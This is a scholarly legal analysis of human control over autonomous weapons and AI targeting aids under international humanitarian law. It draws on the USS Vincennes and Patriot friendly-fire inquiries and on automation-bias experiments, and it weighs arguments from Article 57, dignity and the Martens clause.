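Article 57 begins by requiring "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts read this as an indirect requirement to keep an autonomous weapon under direct supervision, with a chance to intervene. Jensen, who was one of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, recounts that the group took a similar view of the word "constant". They held that the duty continues throughout an operation and requires awareness of the situation at all times, not just during preparation.

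Other states reply that an attacker must take only feasible precautions. On this view, monitoring is one precaution among several, and limiting a weapon to a short mission over an empty area may protect civilians better than a video link. An attacker also has military reasons to do without a link, since transmissions can reveal a unit's position and the enemy can jam them. The feasibility argument is persuasive when the enemy cuts the link, but weaker when the attacker built the weapon without a receiver.

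Suppose a commander has munitions with and without a communications link, and picks the ones without because they need fewer operators. The ICRC would count the precautions that the linked munitions made feasible, so the lack of a link would not excuse her failure to take them. That seems right, because she created the difficulty by choosing the munitions without a link.

Suppose that her government bought only the version without a link. According to Quéguiner, states have no duty to acquire the most precise weapons available, even if they can afford them, so it would be odd if they had a duty to buy radio links. The duty of "constant care" doesn't clearly require buying them either, because it applies to military operations, which include troop movements and manoeuvres but probably not peacetime purchasing. A government's purchases can therefore limit what is feasible for its commanders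 years later, and the main legal check on those purchases is the weapons review.

The commander is still not free to launch. She may have an ordinary aircraft whose pilot could call off the attack. If she has no alternative, she is excused only from taking the precaution that is not feasible. She still may not launch an indiscriminate attack or one that she should expect to cause excessive civilian harm. If she cannot foresee the next nine hours well enough to rule those out, she must shorten the mission or give it up.

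The reason for a design also matters. In 1999 NATO kept its aircraft high to protect them from air defences, which made vehicles harder to identify. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought that flying lower to inspect a convoy that NATO had bombed might have helped, but found no recklessness that would justify criminal charges. Protecting a pilot is a serious reason to accept a worse view of the target. That reason doesn't apply to a munition with nobody aboard, so accepting a worse view needs a different justification, and saving the wages of a few operators is a weak one.

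### When an attack begins

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at eight o'clock. It starts searching its area at nine, and at two in the afternoon it detects a radar and dives. The main rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition does not settle whether this attack began at eight, nine or two.

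Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to decide. One is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger, which could be when the weapon starts matching what it detects to a target profile, when it identifies a possible target, or when it selects one. The other is to look for the human act that sets the attack in motion. The amended mine Protocol supports this second approach, because it applies the ban on indiscriminate use to any "placement" of a mine, long before anyone steps on it. Activating an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent to placing a mine. Boulanin and colleagues allow a possible exception for a weapon activated outside its operational area, which would make nine o'clock a candidate too.

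The ICRC holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that they can do so only before activation because an activated weapon selects targets without them. Jensen would reject the premise that people must make the assessments. The ICRC also treats each engagement as a separate attack, so a gun that fires at five targets carries out five attacks, all starting when somebody switched it on. On the American reading, activation might not be an attack.

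If the attack starts at eight o'clock, the commander must make her judgement by then, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The attack is then under way for six hours, and throughout that time she must cancel it if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. If the attack started only at two o'clock, the duty to cancel would cover little more than the dive.

Even with a late start, the commander would still have legal duties during the six hours. Quéguiner argues that "constant care" is an obligation in its own right, not just an introduction to the rest of Article 57, and it applies to military operations before any attack. The duty to verify also applies to planning. The dispute over timing therefore has more effect on which rule governs those hours than on whether she may ignore what happens during them.

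It is similarly unclear whether an attack ends when somebody deactivates the weapon, when it runs out of ammunition, or when it stops searching. Boulanin and colleagues note that sending a weapon new instructions, such as a different target profile, may start a new attack that needs a new assessment, whereas resuming a suspended attack may not. A radio link gives the commander more control, but sending new instructions over it may oblige her to make another legal judgement.

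### After the strike

Armed forces usually assess the damage from a strike to decide whether to strike again. Whether they were right about the target is a separate question. Suppose the warehouse program leads to strikes on 40 buildings and damage assessment finds 38 destroyed, so the campaign looks 95% successful. But stored ammunition often explodes after a hit, and drones recorded such explosions at only 12 sites. Some ammunition may have burned quietly or been moved, so this does not prove that the other 28 buildings were harmless. It is still a good reason to doubt the program's scores, but nobody will notice it if assessors record only whether each building is still standing.

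A system log can show how the operator used the software, but not what was in the building. Logs matter most for accountability. Boulanin and colleagues treat the ability to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to the people responsible as one of three conditions for respecting IHL. Jensen cites Laura Dickinson's argument that administrative inquiries can lead to organisational reforms in cases that criminal law cannot reach, often because nobody intended the harm.

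These findings help the next operator only if they reach her. During the 1999 campaign, a midday attack on a bridge at Varvarin killed civilians. According to Human Rights Watch, NATO then told pilots not to attack bridges in daylight, at weekends, or on market days and holidays. By contrast, the reported warnings about old data before the Minab strike apparently did not lead anyone to correct the target record.

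Some authority supports treating this kind of learning as a legal duty. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. In 2004 an arbitral commission held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, and its criticisms included Eritrea's failure to act afterwards to prevent a recurrence. This is only one decision, and the failure to learn was one of several faults, but it suggests that an excusable mistake may become inexcusable if repeated.

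The requirement of "constant care" could support a broader duty, since a bombing campaign is a military operation that continues between strikes. But Article 57 does not mention logs, damage surveys or error reports, so it would be hard to argue that the law requires them. A stronger argument is that once headquarters knows that the program mistakes grain stores for ammunition stores, that knowledge is part of the information reasonably available for verifying the next target.

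Feasibility again determines how much effort a force must make to discover its errors. Keeping a drone overhead for ten minutes after the blast usually takes little effort if it is already there, but inspecting the rubble in an enemy-held town may be impossible. The error rate in that town then remains unknown, and the next commander has to allow for that before relying on the program's scores.

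## What is known about how interfaces change decisions

How people use a clearer display or a cancel button determines whether it prevents unlawful attacks. Supporters of the means-only view recommend good interaction because they expect it to help people comply. Those who argue for legal requirements assume that poor interaction can prevent compliance without anyone noticing. Both are factual claims, and the evidence on them comes from two well-investigated accidents, a handful of experiments, and much less certain reports from recent wars. Overall, the evidence that poor interaction does damage is clearer than the evidence that any particular improvement prevents it.

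### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Two missiles hit the airliner seven minutes later. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming down to attack them.

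The Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes recorded every radar track and every button the operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared these recordings with the crew's testimony for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) and found large differences.

| | What the system recorded | What the crew told the captain |
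|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, and above 12,000 feet when he turned the firing key | Descending |
| Speed | Steady at about 380 knots in the last minute | Increasing |
| Identification signal | A code that any aircraft can send, civil or military | A code that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside the civil air corridor, about three nautical miles off its centre line | Veering into an attack position |

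The correct altitude was available on a small text read-out at the operators' consoles. The large screens used by the captain and his senior officers showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. The captain's own screen was showing the gunboats anyway, and he followed the aircraft through spoken reports. Twenty to thirty seconds before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began to call out a falling altitude. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the read-out directly in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

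The mistaken identification had more to do with the equipment. To read an aircraft's identification signal, an operator had to set the range at which the receiver picked up signals, and that setting did not follow the aircraft when he selected it on the display. The operator left the setting on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The F-14 code he received and attributed to the airliner probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's weather.

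Nobody knows for certain why the petty officer reported a descent. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously makes the data fit that belief. The inquiry also allowed for a simpler mistake, such as reading the range as the altitude. Without the tapes, investigators would probably have believed the crew, several of whom recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet. The inquiry concluded that one of them was remembering a figure from about half a minute after the missiles hit, when the aircraft was falling into the sea.

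The inquiry found causes in the interface, training and doctrine, though not very consistently. Fogarty wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He nonetheless recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the receiver setting follow the selected aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for more "human engineering" of the displays.

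Fogarty found the crew adequately trained, except that the captain had reorganised the watch and left an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check on air reports. In roughly the last minute before launch, that officer pressed the wrong button at least five times, and the console kept returning the same instruction to select a weapon. Under regional guidance, ships also had to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, said he would have that corrected.

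Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false altitude had mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered any warning, and could have attacked from its true altitude. Even with a second-by-second record, nobody can say that a better display would have saved the airliner.

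The investigators found no negligence or culpable conduct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, but no discipline. Another official copy of the report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), shows that the Defense Secretary ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had reported. Fogarty worked on Crist's staff, so the command responsible for the operation was investigating itself, and its findings on blame deserve more caution than its reading of the tapes.

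The inquiry does not support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. Crowe noted that the makers of Aegis had never advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew failed to read a number, but they did not overrule a recommendation, because Aegis made none.

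This makes a rule about displays harder to draft. The altitude was accurate, current and readable by a trained operator, so the ship might well have met a requirement that interfaces be understandable. Crist complained that a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing, which is close to saying that the adviser neglected a feasible check, although the inquiry did not apply Article 57. About 25 minutes after the missiles hit, the crew still did not know that anything had gone wrong and reported that they had shot down an F-14.

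### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. According to the US Army, the aircraft were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had classified one as a missile homing in on its radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

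In 1988, the crew of the Vincennes did not look at the machine's data, which were correct. In Iraq in 2003, crews acted on a machine's incorrect classification. Advice to rely less on the machine might have saved the airmen in Iraq, but it would not have helped the passengers in 1988.

The board found three main shortfalls. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received so little information from other air-defence systems that one could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Finally, Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures did not suit the war it was used in. Its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, so it ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. But the war brought nine ballistic missile engagements amid some 41,000 flights by coalition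 aircraft.

Patriot performed well against missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put its friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, matching two aircraft among eleven targets. Two errors in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. A system can therefore correctly identify more than 99.99% of the aircraft around it and still direct almost a fifth of its engagements at its own side. This happened because real targets were very rare, as in the earlier example where only 28% of flags were correct.

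The board's findings cast doubt on the United States' 2018 conclusion that better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent such accidents. The procedure was largely automatic and the training taught operators to trust the system, so a crew that followed both more closely might have been no safer. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software and displays as well as new training.

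The evidence does not allow a precise division of blame. The board's full report is classified and, according to its public summary, there is often too little data to establish exact causes. The Army later changed hardware, software and tactics together, so even a perfect record since then would not show how much the displays had contributed.

### Experiments on taking advice

Accidents show that people and machines can fail together, but measuring how often requires many people doing the same task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers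 described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the trials in which they could. The estimated chance of switching to follow the AI was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The paper compares this rise and fall to the overconfidence of beginners. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only about two percentage points.

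But switching was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time. Participants averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would have scored about 50%. Taking the advice would do little to lower the accuracy of someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart, so the survey is better evidence of who trusts AI than of who trusts it too much.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the estimated chance of switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. The cadets' figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), but the gap is large.

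As the paper acknowledges, the study cannot show that military education caused the gap, though it would be good news if it did. People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, the two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were much better at the task from the start, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the comparison group. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and several other differences, so skill at recognising aircraft is probably not the whole explanation. Still, the participants were students looking at still pictures, not people in battle with lives at stake.

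Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to accept good advice. The 45% is probably far too high. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, which is close to that total, so their count seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and keeping that answer did not mean rejecting the advice.

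The two groups also responded differently to statements about the adviser's reliability. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper interprets this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to test results is sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets who heeded it gained nothing. Trained operators may therefore be more easily misled by an unreliable label such as "95% accurate", because they have learned to take test results seriously.

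Both surveys tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether they fail to act when a machine raises no alarm. That second error matters a great deal for autonomous weapons. The main risk with the frigate's gun is that its operator lets it fire at a light aircraft because nothing on the display suggests a problem. The surveys are therefore better evidence about decision-support systems than about supervising a weapon that fires by itself.

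### Explanations and human approval

Software that explains its output does not always help operators catch more errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs push users to check the output independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Puscas similarly warns that dashboards meant to reveal an AI's reasoning add complexity, which can compromise human control.

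An explanation from the warehouse program might give the analyst false confidence. Suppose the program marks three lorries at the loading bay as the reason for its score of 87. The analyst sees the lorries and feels that she has checked the score. But she has only confirmed that the lorries are there, and because grain stores have lorries too, she still doesn't know whether they indicate ammunition. She might do better if the program hid its score until she had recorded her own opinion of the footage.

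Participants in the surveys always gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Analysts who see the recommendation first may rely on it more than the surveys suggest.

Requiring a person to approve each target may be a weak safeguard against a computer's mistakes. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey 2018), a paper for a campaigning group of scientists, describes an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's choice became significantly less accurate when its recommendation was wrong. Sharkey concludes that this form of control is unacceptable. This conclusion fits the American remark that someone who presses a button by reflex exercises little judgement, but the experiment does not establish it, because people who approve a machine's choices can do worse when the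 machine is wrong and still do better overall.

Suppose that analysts working alone judge 80% of buildings correctly. When asked to approve software's judgments, they are right about 96% of the buildings the software gets right, but only half of those it gets wrong. In a district where the software is right about 95 buildings in 100, the analysts judge about 94 correctly, up from 80. In a district where it is right about only 60, the same analysts, using the same screen and approval procedure, judge about 78 correctly, which is worse than working alone.

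Even in the good district, the analysts do worse than before on the five buildings that the software gets wrong. Those errors are likely to resemble one another, so one flaw in the software can put many similar buildings at risk. An army may reasonably accept this in exchange for fewer mistakes overall. It still has to do everything feasible to verify each target, and it now knows where its people are least likely to notice an error.

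More accurate software does not necessarily reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen a program be right 500 times has less reason to check the footage the next time. An upgrade may therefore reduce the number of wrong recommendations while making people more likely to accept each one that remains.

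The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. Sharkey blames the Patriot shoot-downs on crews having to veto an attack quickly, but the Defense Science Board's summary does not mention how long they had. In the nine-country survey, harder rounds raised switching by about three and a half percentage points. But those rounds always came last, and they changed both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft people could see, so the survey does not show how much difference three extra seconds make.

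*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) also addresses the frigate's dilemma, in which whoever has time to think has not yet seen the target. It warns that handing someone an impossible decision at the last moment makes that person a scapegoat for the system's design.

### Gaza and Minab

Reports from current wars are more relevant than student surveys but much harder to verify. Kahn and colleagues state as fact that Israel has used the Gospel and Lavender systems to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. Accounts differ on what the people approving those recommendations did. Kahn and colleagues consider the early accounts of twenty-second approvals probably wrong, and say that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. Both claims appear in a footnote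 that relies on one article in the *Washington Post*.

These accounts imply different remedies. A better interface, more time or more staff might have helped if operators approved targets by reflex. But if commanders had knowingly accepted a high error rate, a clearer screen would only have shown operators a risk their superiors had already accepted. Both accounts could also be true. To find out, an investigator would need the system's logs, including how long each approval took and how many recommendations people rejected, and an independent check of who the targets were.

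The American figures are mostly about speed. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. Maven combines data from many sources to find targets. The comparison does not include how often the twenty people identified the wrong target. During the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

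There is no serious doubt that the strike on the school in Minab, on the first day of that war, killed many children, but the cause of the mistake is uncertain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed too much reliance on AI, as well as the outdated records and ignored warnings. It adds that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

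These statements and the reported internal finding of human error could all be true. Software can pass on an old record exactly as intended, just as Aegis worked as designed while the crew of the Vincennes misjudged the airliner. Minab is weak evidence about interfaces until the Pentagon publishes what the screen showed, though it is strong evidence of the harm bad data can do.

### A rule about features or a rule about testing

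Across these very different settings, a person's presence did not guarantee a check. Officers on the Vincennes missed a correct number, Patriot crews acted on a wrong classification, and some cadets abandoned correct answers because of bad advice. These cases support the worry that poor interaction can defeat compliance without anyone noticing. They also count against any legal argument that treats human approval as proof of verification.

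The effects of remedies are much less consistent. At West Point, training was associated with better resistance to wrong advice, but Patriot crews learned in training to trust software that then misled them. Explanations can help people check an output or reassure them without good reason. A statement about reliability strongly influenced cadets but hardly affected the public. A law requiring every targeting system to display an explanation and a confidence score would therefore be hard to justify on this evidence, and might make things worse in some cases. Van Diggelen and colleagues similarly argue that no simple design checklist can capture meaningful human control.

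The law could still set one general standard instead of relying only on case-by-case judgement. It could require that the people using a system be able to notice the errors that matter under the conditions they are likely to face, and leave each state to show by testing that a particular system meets that standard. Experiments cannot settle whether existing law already contains such a standard, because that is a question of interpretation, but they can change what counts as due care. A military that has read its own reports on the Vincennes and Patriot can hardly claim that either kind of failure was unforeseeable.

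Such testing is difficult when errors are rare. If software makes one mistake in every thousand recommendations, testers would have to run about 30,000 recommendations to see 30 mistakes, so in practice they have to plant errors. If users catch all 30, the testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than one error in ten would get past them. But people who meet 30 errors in an afternoon soon become suspicious, and the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that they relax again when a system is nearly always right. A realistic test therefore has to spread its planted errors thinly through long stretches of correct output, and use the people who will do the job, working at the speed their headquarters will expect.

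## Whether human judgement has legal value apart from preventing civilian harm

Testing could also show that the machine does better without people. Suppose an army runs 10,000 realistic trials of a drone that searches an area for enemy soldiers and attacks them. When trained crews judge each attack, they hit civilians 40 times and surrendering soldiers 8 times. When the drone works alone after activation, it hits civilians 10 times and surrendering soldiers twice. If it would still be unlawful to use the drone without a crew judging each attack, human judgement must have legal value apart from its results.

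*The human nature of international humanitarian law*, an ICRC blog post that does not state ICRC policy, discusses whether IHL requires the "best protections possible" for victims of war or only the best "humanly possible". If IHL requires the best possible, an army should probably prefer a drone that would protect victims better than a person would, and according to the post, some people will argue that states must develop such weapons. If IHL requires only the best humanly possible, the drone may only be used to advise a person.

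There is little public evidence for such a drone. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks it is only a matter of time before machines comply with IHL better than soldiers, whose judgement suffers from bias, stress and anger. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, call this kind of confidence "an article of faith". They point out that one of Heller's accuracy figures comes from a company's own material, and another from a promotional video for a scanner used to look for hidden weapons in places like shopping malls.

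The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) has better examples, but most of them don't involve machines replacing human judgement. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge for seven years before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This shows how much guidance can improve a weapon's aim, but people had chosen the target. It is still useful to suppose that machines could follow the rules better than people, because this separates the legal question from the technical one. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Shany and Shereshevsky accept this for the sake of argument and still object to using the machines.

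### The wording of Article 57

One argument for a human judge relies on the text of Additional Protocol I.

1. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target and assess the expected civilian harm.
2. Only people, and the states and groups they act for, can have such duties.
3. People do not carry out these duties if they leave the judgements to a machine.
4. Every attack therefore needs a person who has judged it.

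The United States accepts the second premise, and its position on human judgement is close to the conclusion. The third premise is difficult because laws assign tasks to people for different reasons. A bylaw might require householders to clear the snow from their paths just so that somebody is responsible for it, in which case a heated path that melts the snow would comply. But a law that requires a jury to decide guilt calls for the jurors' own judgement, so software would not satisfy it even if it convicted fewer innocent people.

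Article 57 could be read as valuing human judgement in itself or only as a means of preventing civilian harm. Its drafters finished in 1977, when no machine could weigh that harm against military advantage, so they may just have been describing who did the weighing at the time. States' later statements don't settle the question, because Jensen found "a complete lack of consensus" among states on whether the law requires human control.

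The jury reading is more persuasive for proportionality than for distinction. Testers can find out whether the drone hit a civilian, but they have no set of correct answers for whether the harm from an attack was excessive. The ICRC blog post treats proportionality as best applied when an attack accomplishes the mission with the least civilian harm. But that harm may still be excessive if the mission was trivial. Calling a machine "better" at this judgement requires a standard for how much harm a given advantage justifies, and a person has to set that standard. The ICRC told the CCW's expert group in 2019 that IHL rules require "context-specific judgments" by combatants, which suggests that setting a general standard in advance may not be enough.

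Even so, a person can judge many attacks in advance, as the frigate's captain did. A commander who activates the drone for an hour over a trench line, with no civilians nearby, can decide beforehand that every attack it might make would be proportionate. If she instead sends it over a town for a week, with instructions to attack whenever the expected harm is not excessive, she leaves each decision about proportionality to the drone. That is unlawful on the jury reading, however good the drone's record is, but it could be lawful on the snow reading if she had good reason to trust that record.

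If the textual argument succeeds, the commander needs most of her information before activation. The interface would have to show her where and how long the drone will search, what it will attack, how many civilians are likely to be there, and how much expected harm would stop it from attacking. She would not need live video for this purpose, although the duty to cancel an attack might require it.

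### Killing someone whom nobody has considered

The second argument is about dignity, and applies to soldiers as well as civilians. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which reports on a meeting with independent experts, summarises it as the claim that it matters how people are killed as well as whether they are. The report quotes Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, who warned that people would become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

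The dignity argument holds that enemy soldiers keep their dignity even when it is lawful to kill them, and that respecting it requires a human being to consider the particular person before killing him. An autonomous drone kills people whom nobody has considered, so on this view it fails to respect their dignity even if it never makes a mistake. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article by Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, recommends that campaigners rely on dignity rather than distinction because better technology is less likely to answer an objection based on dignity.

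Artillery is a problem for the second premise. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away may kill twenty people without anyone having considered any of them individually, and the attack can still be lawful. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* states the general difficulty that opponents have to find a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always conflicts with dignity, and opponents have not agreed on one.

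Schwarz and Renic reply that soldiers who fire at people they cannot see still understand what killing is and can take responsibility for it, whereas a machine can do neither. This is true, but the officer who activates the drone also understands what killing is. Heller argues that the people who set the machine's targeting rules have already decided to kill.

According to the ICRC report, someone using an ordinary weapon chooses a specific target, or group of targets, at a particular place and time, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon, like the frigate's captain, approves attacks in advance and so does not specifically intend each one. This difference matters morally, but existing law does not treat it as decisive, since anti-vehicle mines can be lawful even though nobody chooses their victims either. The dignity argument is therefore better as a reason to change the law than as an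 account of what IHL already forbids.

Shany and Shereshevsky try to connect dignity more closely to the law. IHL permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants but never obliges them to. They cite George Orwell, who wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he held his fire when a half-dressed enemy soldier ran along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, and a machine programmed to attack every lawful target would have. On their view, the freedom to refuse is part of human dignity, whether people use it out of pity or on a whim. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on soldiers being kind, which matters because Heller can point to cases where anger or fear makes soldiers crueller.

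This version fits IHL better, but it has a gap. The law permits the commander to activate the drone without requiring it, so she also has a choice. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument requires that choice to last until the moment of attack, but a permission does not usually come with a duty to preserve it. For example, the law lets people choose whether to sell their houses, but a seller who signs a contract today must complete the sale next month. Similarly, a gunner cannot change his mind after firing an unguided shell.

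They also accept that a machine might be justified despite the loss of choice if it greatly reduced harm, and that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken part of their case. They do not say how large the reduction must be, so it is unclear whether cutting wrongful attacks on civilians from 40 to 10 would be enough.

### The Martens clause

The third argument relies on the Martens clause, which first appeared in a Hague convention of 1899 and is now in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I. When treaties do not cover a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of international law derived from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience".

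The argument from the Martens Clause is that no treaty settles whether a machine may choose whom to kill, so the clause applies, and humanity and public conscience require a human decision. Human Rights Watch (2025) holds that the clause creates a legal obligation to take ethical concerns into account, and that the principles of humanity require respect for life and dignity. It links humane treatment to compassion, which machines do not feel. On public conscience, the ICRC's 2018 report cites opinion polls that suggest general opposition to autonomous weapons.

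Lawyers dispute each step. The ICRC itself acknowledges a debate over whether the clause is a binding test of a weapon's lawfulness or an ethical guideline. Even a binding duty to take ethical concerns into account would be weaker than a ban, since a government could consider them and still use the drone. The *U.S. Delegation Statement on Overarching Issues* (2015) denied that the clause prohibits any particular weapon. It argued that the clause recognises that customary principles govern where no specific rule applies, and that a weapon is lawful unless some rule prohibits it. It accepted that humanity and public conscience might indicate emerging norms.

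The United States went further in 2024 and used the clause to support new technology. It argued that if a technology advances values such as the protection of civilians, using it is "likely to be more ethical" than refraining. That argument would favour using the drone in the test case.

The American reading is incomplete because the clause also protects combatants. Suppose that in one month human crews lawfully kill 200 enemy soldiers and 20 civilians. In similar conditions, the drones attack every soldier they can and kill 300 soldiers and 5 civilians, also lawfully. Civilian deaths fall by 15, but total deaths rise from 220 to 305. A commander can't determine from the principle of humanity which month was better. Shany and Shereshevsky worry about this change from selective force to all the force the law allows.

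The ICRC's best reply is that concern for humanity has led states to negotiate bans before, including the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which protects soldiers' eyes as well as civilians'. But the ICRC recognises that earlier debates were about what weapons do to people, whereas the current debate is also about how the decision to kill is made. Those bans also needed treaties, so they do not show that the Martens Clause can prohibit a weapon by itself.

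Public conscience is no easier to apply. A poll would address the test case only if respondents were told that the drone makes fewer mistakes. Governments may also disagree about dignity. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), China's submissions to the expert group included essentially every objection in the ICRC's report except the dignity objection.

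Shany and Shereshevsky see some support for human control in the principle of humanity, but they warn against deriving new duties from it, because military lawyers could use the equally general principle of military necessity to justify more harm, such as the harm caused by withholding consent to relief operations. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer new rules of IHL, and think human rights law offers a firmer basis in the meantime. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, stated that nobody should put autonomous weapons into operation unless their use conforms with the right to life. But the committee left the hard questions open, and governments may not accept human rights law as a guide to choosing targets in battle. If they did, any requirement of human control would come from human rights law rather than IHL.

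### What the person would need to see

A person whose role is to respect dignity needs different information from one whose role is to prevent mistakes, so an interface designed for one role may work poorly for the other.

| Reason for having a person | What the person needs | Would approving by reflex be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Error rates, local conditions and independent evidence about the target | No, if a further check was feasible |
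| The wording of Article 57 | The limits of the mission and the expected civilian harm | No, unless somebody else had already judged the attack |
| Dignity, as consideration of each person | A view of that person and time to think | No |
| Dignity, as freedom to refuse | Notice of the attack and a working way to stop it | Probably |

The table has no row for the Martens clause because what the clause requires depends on what "humanity" means. The person needs the information in the first row if humanity means fewer civilian deaths, and the information in the third row if it means compassion.

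In the last row, strangely, an operator who approved a strike after two seconds would satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky's version of dignity while breaching the duty to verify. Their version relies on the formal ability to choose, and the operator was free to refuse. For the same reason, they do not extend their objection to decision-support systems, even ones that users nearly always defer to. Heyns wanted a person to "decide afresh" each time, which someone approving by reflex hardly does. Schwarz and Renic also object to treating such approval as real control, and cite an account of people authorising as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

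Accuracy and consideration can also require different evidence. Phone records may be the best proof that a man is a fighter, but relying on them reduces him to data, as Heyns feared. Live video of him smoking outside a tent may make an operator hesitate to kill him, even though it does not show whether he is a fighter. It could make her less accurate if she judges him by his clothes. The ICRC's report suggests that operators may need continuous awareness of the situation, a two-way link and enough time to respond. It bases this on moral responsibility, so operators might need them even where they did not reduce errors.

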